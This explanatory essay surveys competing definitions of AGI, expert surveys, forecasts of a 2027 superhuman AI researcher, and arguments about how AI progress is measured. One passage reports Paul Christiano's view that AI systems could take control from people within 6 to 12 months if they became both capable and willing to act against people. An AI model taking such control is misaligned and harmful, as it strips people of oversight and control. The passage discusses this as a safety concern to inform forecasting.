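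Some of this disagreement is about which abilities should count toward general capability, and no experiment can settle that. The rest is about how fast the systems will improve, whether progress on work that can be checked carries over to work that requires judgment, and how to measure the remaining gap.

### Four definitions and their verdicts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

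| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but still scored zero on memory storage, the ability to learn new information and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

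Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for these two models. A late-2026 model would surely do better on reasoning, but its memory score would depend on whether the tester accepts an agent's notes as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide a model's weak memory. They suggest that real memory might need a part of the model whose weights keep changing with experience. An agent that rereads its notes could pass some of their tests, such as recalling a story after a delay, without any change to its weights. If the notes don't count, even a model with full marks on everything else would score only 90.

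In a *Nature* Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the models of early 2026 already did. They informally defined this as being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and rejected requirements that no person meets, such as knowing everything or never making mistakes. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they used: adequate conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary discoveries. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen their case.

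Chen and colleagues also don't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A company could accept their conclusion and still not know whether to let an agent use its billing program unsupervised.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that similar answers can come from very different processes. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on Daily Nous. An enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Good answers therefore don't guarantee intelligence, but this is a weak objection to a model that proves an open conjecture, because nobody had an answer to put in the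 table. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed models' early successes on open problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, which is harder to maintain now that models have settled some much more important problems.

Their complaint about reliability has held up better. They note that current systems depend heavily on people to set tasks, judge results and correct errors, and this is still true for much of the work inside AI companies.

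OpenAI has long defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The definition once had legal force. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) explains that under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would share revenue until an independent panel confirmed that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with fixed dates, so no panel has had to decide.

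The published evidence suggests that the systems of late 2026 don't meet this definition. OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October. According to 虎嗅网's essay on GPT-6, an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months after it fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. Elon Musk uses a different economic standard, the ability to do all digital work independently, and expects AI to meet it by the end of 2027.

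The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. By his definition, a system that has practiced a skill a billion times may be very good at it without being very intelligent. The ARC-AGI-3 games test how efficiently a system learns, and by November the best models had nearly perfect scores and needed few actions when they could keep their memory between moves. But they had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. 虎嗅网 also points out that the notation Astra invented during the games was lost afterward.

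Chen and colleagues reject learning efficiency as a requirement. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That reasoning works for judging how well a system performs today. It is less helpful to an employer who needs an agent to learn the company's own procedures, which its earlier practice has not covered.

| Definition | Verdict on the best systems of late 2026 | What decides it |
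|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks) | Probably not met | Whether notes count as memory |
| Flexible competence (Chen) | Met since at least February | Comparison with individual people |
| Most valuable work (OpenAI) | Not met on published evidence | Reliability without help |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Nearly met in unfamiliar games, uncertain elsewhere | Whether training data counts as experience |

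虎嗅网's essay on GPT-6 argues that people would stop disagreeing about whether AGI had arrived if it really had, so their disagreement is evidence that it hasn't. But people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing whatever the systems can do.

### Surveys of researchers

Small changes in wording can also move an expert forecast by decades. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

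A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to how each question was framed. The combined forecast for tasks had also moved by 13 years since the previous year's survey, which put the date at 2060.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether current methods would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a respondent who expected a new method to succeed in 2028 could have given the same answer. Commentators still often cite the result as evidence that researchers think AGI is far off.

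Both surveys are too old to reflect the systems of late 2026. A more recent exercise asked for predictions that could be checked within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that forecasters expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. The same forecasters underestimated revenue, predicting about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

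### The case for rapid progress in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, avoids some of the trouble with definitions by forecasting a choice that a company would make. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

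Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI has sped up progress at the company by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
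| Extend the speedup that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These estimates are close together but not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, it gave later dates than February, because the speedup had then grown less abruptly than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November.

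The 1.7 is also uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, METR's range for the overall speedup implies that AI made progress between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast. If progress had doubled but AI accounted for only 40% of the increase, AI would have made progress 1.25 times as fast.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, is even more worried about the near future. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. His reasoning depends on safety as well as capability, because a takeover would require systems that are both powerful enough and willing to act against people. His estimate and the AI Futures Project's forecast therefore concern different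 events.

Mowshowitz warns against confusing such forecasts with one another. A "timeline" can mean the time until a company builds a certain system, until that system affects the physical world, or until people can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving.

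### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, and they expect the last two to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

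Their strongest argument is that better models don't remove these delays. A hospital has to test an agent, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain staff. A more capable agent may need more testing if it does more consequential work. This fits the usage records, which show that many developers wanted limits and ways to undo an agent's actions before giving it more freedom.

The best reply is that AI companies face few of these delays in their own research. Anthropic can give a new model to its researchers on the day it is ready, without asking a regulator or redesigning a factory, so slow adoption in hospitals need not keep that research from producing much better models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many applications also need feedback from the outside world. A self-driving car improves partly by driving on real roads, where developers can't safely rush it, and research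 inside a company can't fully replace that experience.

The two sides are therefore partly forecasting different events. AI could take over most research at one company in 2027 and still take decades to change most workplaces. They disagree more directly about whether a system that automates research could soon find ways around the delays elsewhere.

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, questions the forecast for AI research itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple calculation shows what that could mean. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce k further units, which then produce k² more, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

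total progress = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If feedback sustains itself at k = 1 and is now 5 to 10 times too weak to do so, k is between 0.1 and 0.2. The feedback then adds only 11% to 25% to the progress people would have made without it. Naam thinks the feedback is weak because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so researchers need rapidly growing resources to maintain the same pace.

METR's assessment came out about six weeks after Naam's essay, and an effect of 1.7 is much larger than this simple calculation would suggest. But it doesn't refute him, because a tool can make research much faster once without starting a self-reinforcing process. Such a process would require each new generation of AI to raise the pace enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. METR measured a change in pace over about a year, which is too short to show whether the increases will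 continue.

The 2027 forecast could also be correct even if Naam is right about runaway growth. The AI Futures Project's straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation, and it still puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. To reject that date, a skeptic has to argue that the recent pace won't last or that the line measures the wrong thing. Naam admits he could be the next in a long series of forecasters to underestimate AI, and says better data are needed.

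### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026. The existing trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. It had also succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

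She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November update estimated that recent models had a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. By that estimate, her January forecast was too low and her March correction too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but it illustrates how a careful forecaster can overcorrect after one surprising result.

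The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo later compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, preliminary data had raised this figure to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

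The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

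Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published each prediction and result so others could check them. Averaging by individual prediction rather than by category would have given 75% in February instead of about 65%.

In February 2026 the group also judged that AI's contribution to research speed was behind the scenario. By November, it thought the contribution was five months ahead. The change partly reflects how hard AI's contribution is to measure, though it may really have grown that quickly. In February the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025, and the November figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share.

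The group's other forecasts have moved too. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. If ten doublings remain, that change alone brings the date forward by 15 months. He also lowered the 80% time horizon such a system would need from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months at 4 months per doubling.

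That second change was a judgment about how to interpret a number, not a new measurement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later wrote that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and called this a huge weakness of their method. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

These records give a reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges, because several of the people who follow the evidence most closely changed their forecasts by a year or more during 2026. The records don't support the claim that forecasters are always too slow or always too fast.

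### Whether progress carries over to judgment

Most of these arguments depend on whether AI that improves at checkable work also improves at judgment. The first method in the AI Futures Project's table extrapolates "research taste," the ability to choose experiments worth doing. In the typical run of the group's model that matches METR's estimate, AI already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If AI's taste is actually much worse than that, or improves more slowly than its coding, the 2027 dates are too early.

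The direct evidence is mixed. Models have become better at designing evaluations for METR but are not yet useful for it, and OpenAI's staff have complained about their agents' research judgment. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' real work than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, and experts disagree about what the gap means.

Skeptics can point out that reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable score, which a research direction doesn't provide. Models may also handle uncertainty differently from people. In an experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models usually gave a confident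 answer. An unattended agent that did the same would be slow to ask for help. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Optimists reasonably reply that research may need less judgment when each attempt takes little time and computing power. An agent that can try fifty ideas overnight can find a good one without much judgment, provided that experiments can distinguish good ideas from bad ones. This works for a small change to a training program, but less well for an experiment that uses a large part of a company's computers for a month, and the most important choices may involve experiments of that kind.

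In another reply, Cotra argues that work often becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can split a month-long project, and a year-long one almost always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, dividing a huge project into 80-hour pieces and keeping records for the others. The agents could then work on projects of any size without any further increase in time horizon.

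Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a project well is itself hard. She guesses that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no sense of the whole might take two months and require mostly judgment. On this view, agents may not need good judgment at every step, but some agent or person needs it when planning the work.

Better evidence would come from giving each new generation of models the same judgment tasks and having experts grade the models' work mixed with people's, without knowing which is which. METR's evaluation-design task is a start. Kapoor says much more work is needed, and Newsroom America reports that experts expect definitive answers about automated AI research to take a long time.

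### Whether "close" has a clear meaning

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) says he thinks much of this argument lacks a proper unit. To call progress fast, slow or accelerating, we would need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He argues that no measure of AI has this property. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

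Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which are equal units of time but not units of ability. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled it, would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in hours.

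The choice of scale affects forecasts as well as descriptions. Suppose horizons measured four months apart are 10, 20 and 40 hours. A forecaster who expects the doubling to continue will predict a horizon of 320 hours after another 12 months. One who expects the last increase of 20 hours to repeat every four months will predict that reaching 320 hours takes 56 months. Past data can fit one pattern better than the other, but that doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue.

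The Epoch Capabilities Index has a different weakness. It estimates each model's capability from its scores on about 50 benchmarks, using the formula

score = S(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve. With the usual curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times as large. Epoch's own comparison found that the two fit the data almost equally well, so the size of a unit depends partly on a choice of formula. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, about 162. That doesn't make Fable 8% more capable, because the zero point is also a convention.

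Lewis accepts that the choice of curve changes the overall picture only a little. He is more concerned that the benchmarks changed. Many of those released since 2024 test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. They also separate strong models more sharply than older benchmarks did. Both changes could make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones that need many correct steps in a row. If these changes made progress look faster, the two measures may not independently confirm the faster trend that both show in 2024. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

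His argument also applies to the estimate behind the November forecasts. METR found that Anthropic's models went from gaining about 15 points a year on the company's version of the index to gaining about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Calling that a doubling of progress assumes that later points are worth as much as earlier ones. Anthropic's safety threshold also depends on a doubling, so how progress is measured matters for policy as well as for forecasts.

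Forecasters can reply that they don't need a perfect scale to predict when a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones, because that event doesn't depend on how anyone measures capability. This is a strong defense of their question, but it only partly defends the dates they predict, since they get those dates by extending trends on the kind of scale Lewis criticizes. The best protection against a flawed scale is to use several unrelated measures and see whether they give similar dates.

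Lewis also considers a more hopeful comparison with temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, yet scientists still developed a scale with equal units. But they had fixed points such as freezing and boiling, and their instruments differed only slightly. Some measures of AI show progress as a straight line and others as an exponential curve, and there are few fixed points to check them against.

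*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people at some things while remaining far below them at others. Schneider rejects the assumption that AI moves along one line from narrow ability to human-level ability and then beyond. If she is right, a system can be past the human level in mathematics and far short of it in running a shop, so no single distance from human level describes both.

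For now, Lewis recommends replacing general questions with specific ones and treats economic measures as the least bad summary, because a price shows what an improvement is worth to someone. But these measures conflict too. When he wrote in August 2026, AI companies' revenue and investment were growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment was hard to detect. People who expect rapid change can cite the revenue. Those who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view can cite the employment figures, since they would expect little visible effect on jobs while companies are still working out how to use the technology.
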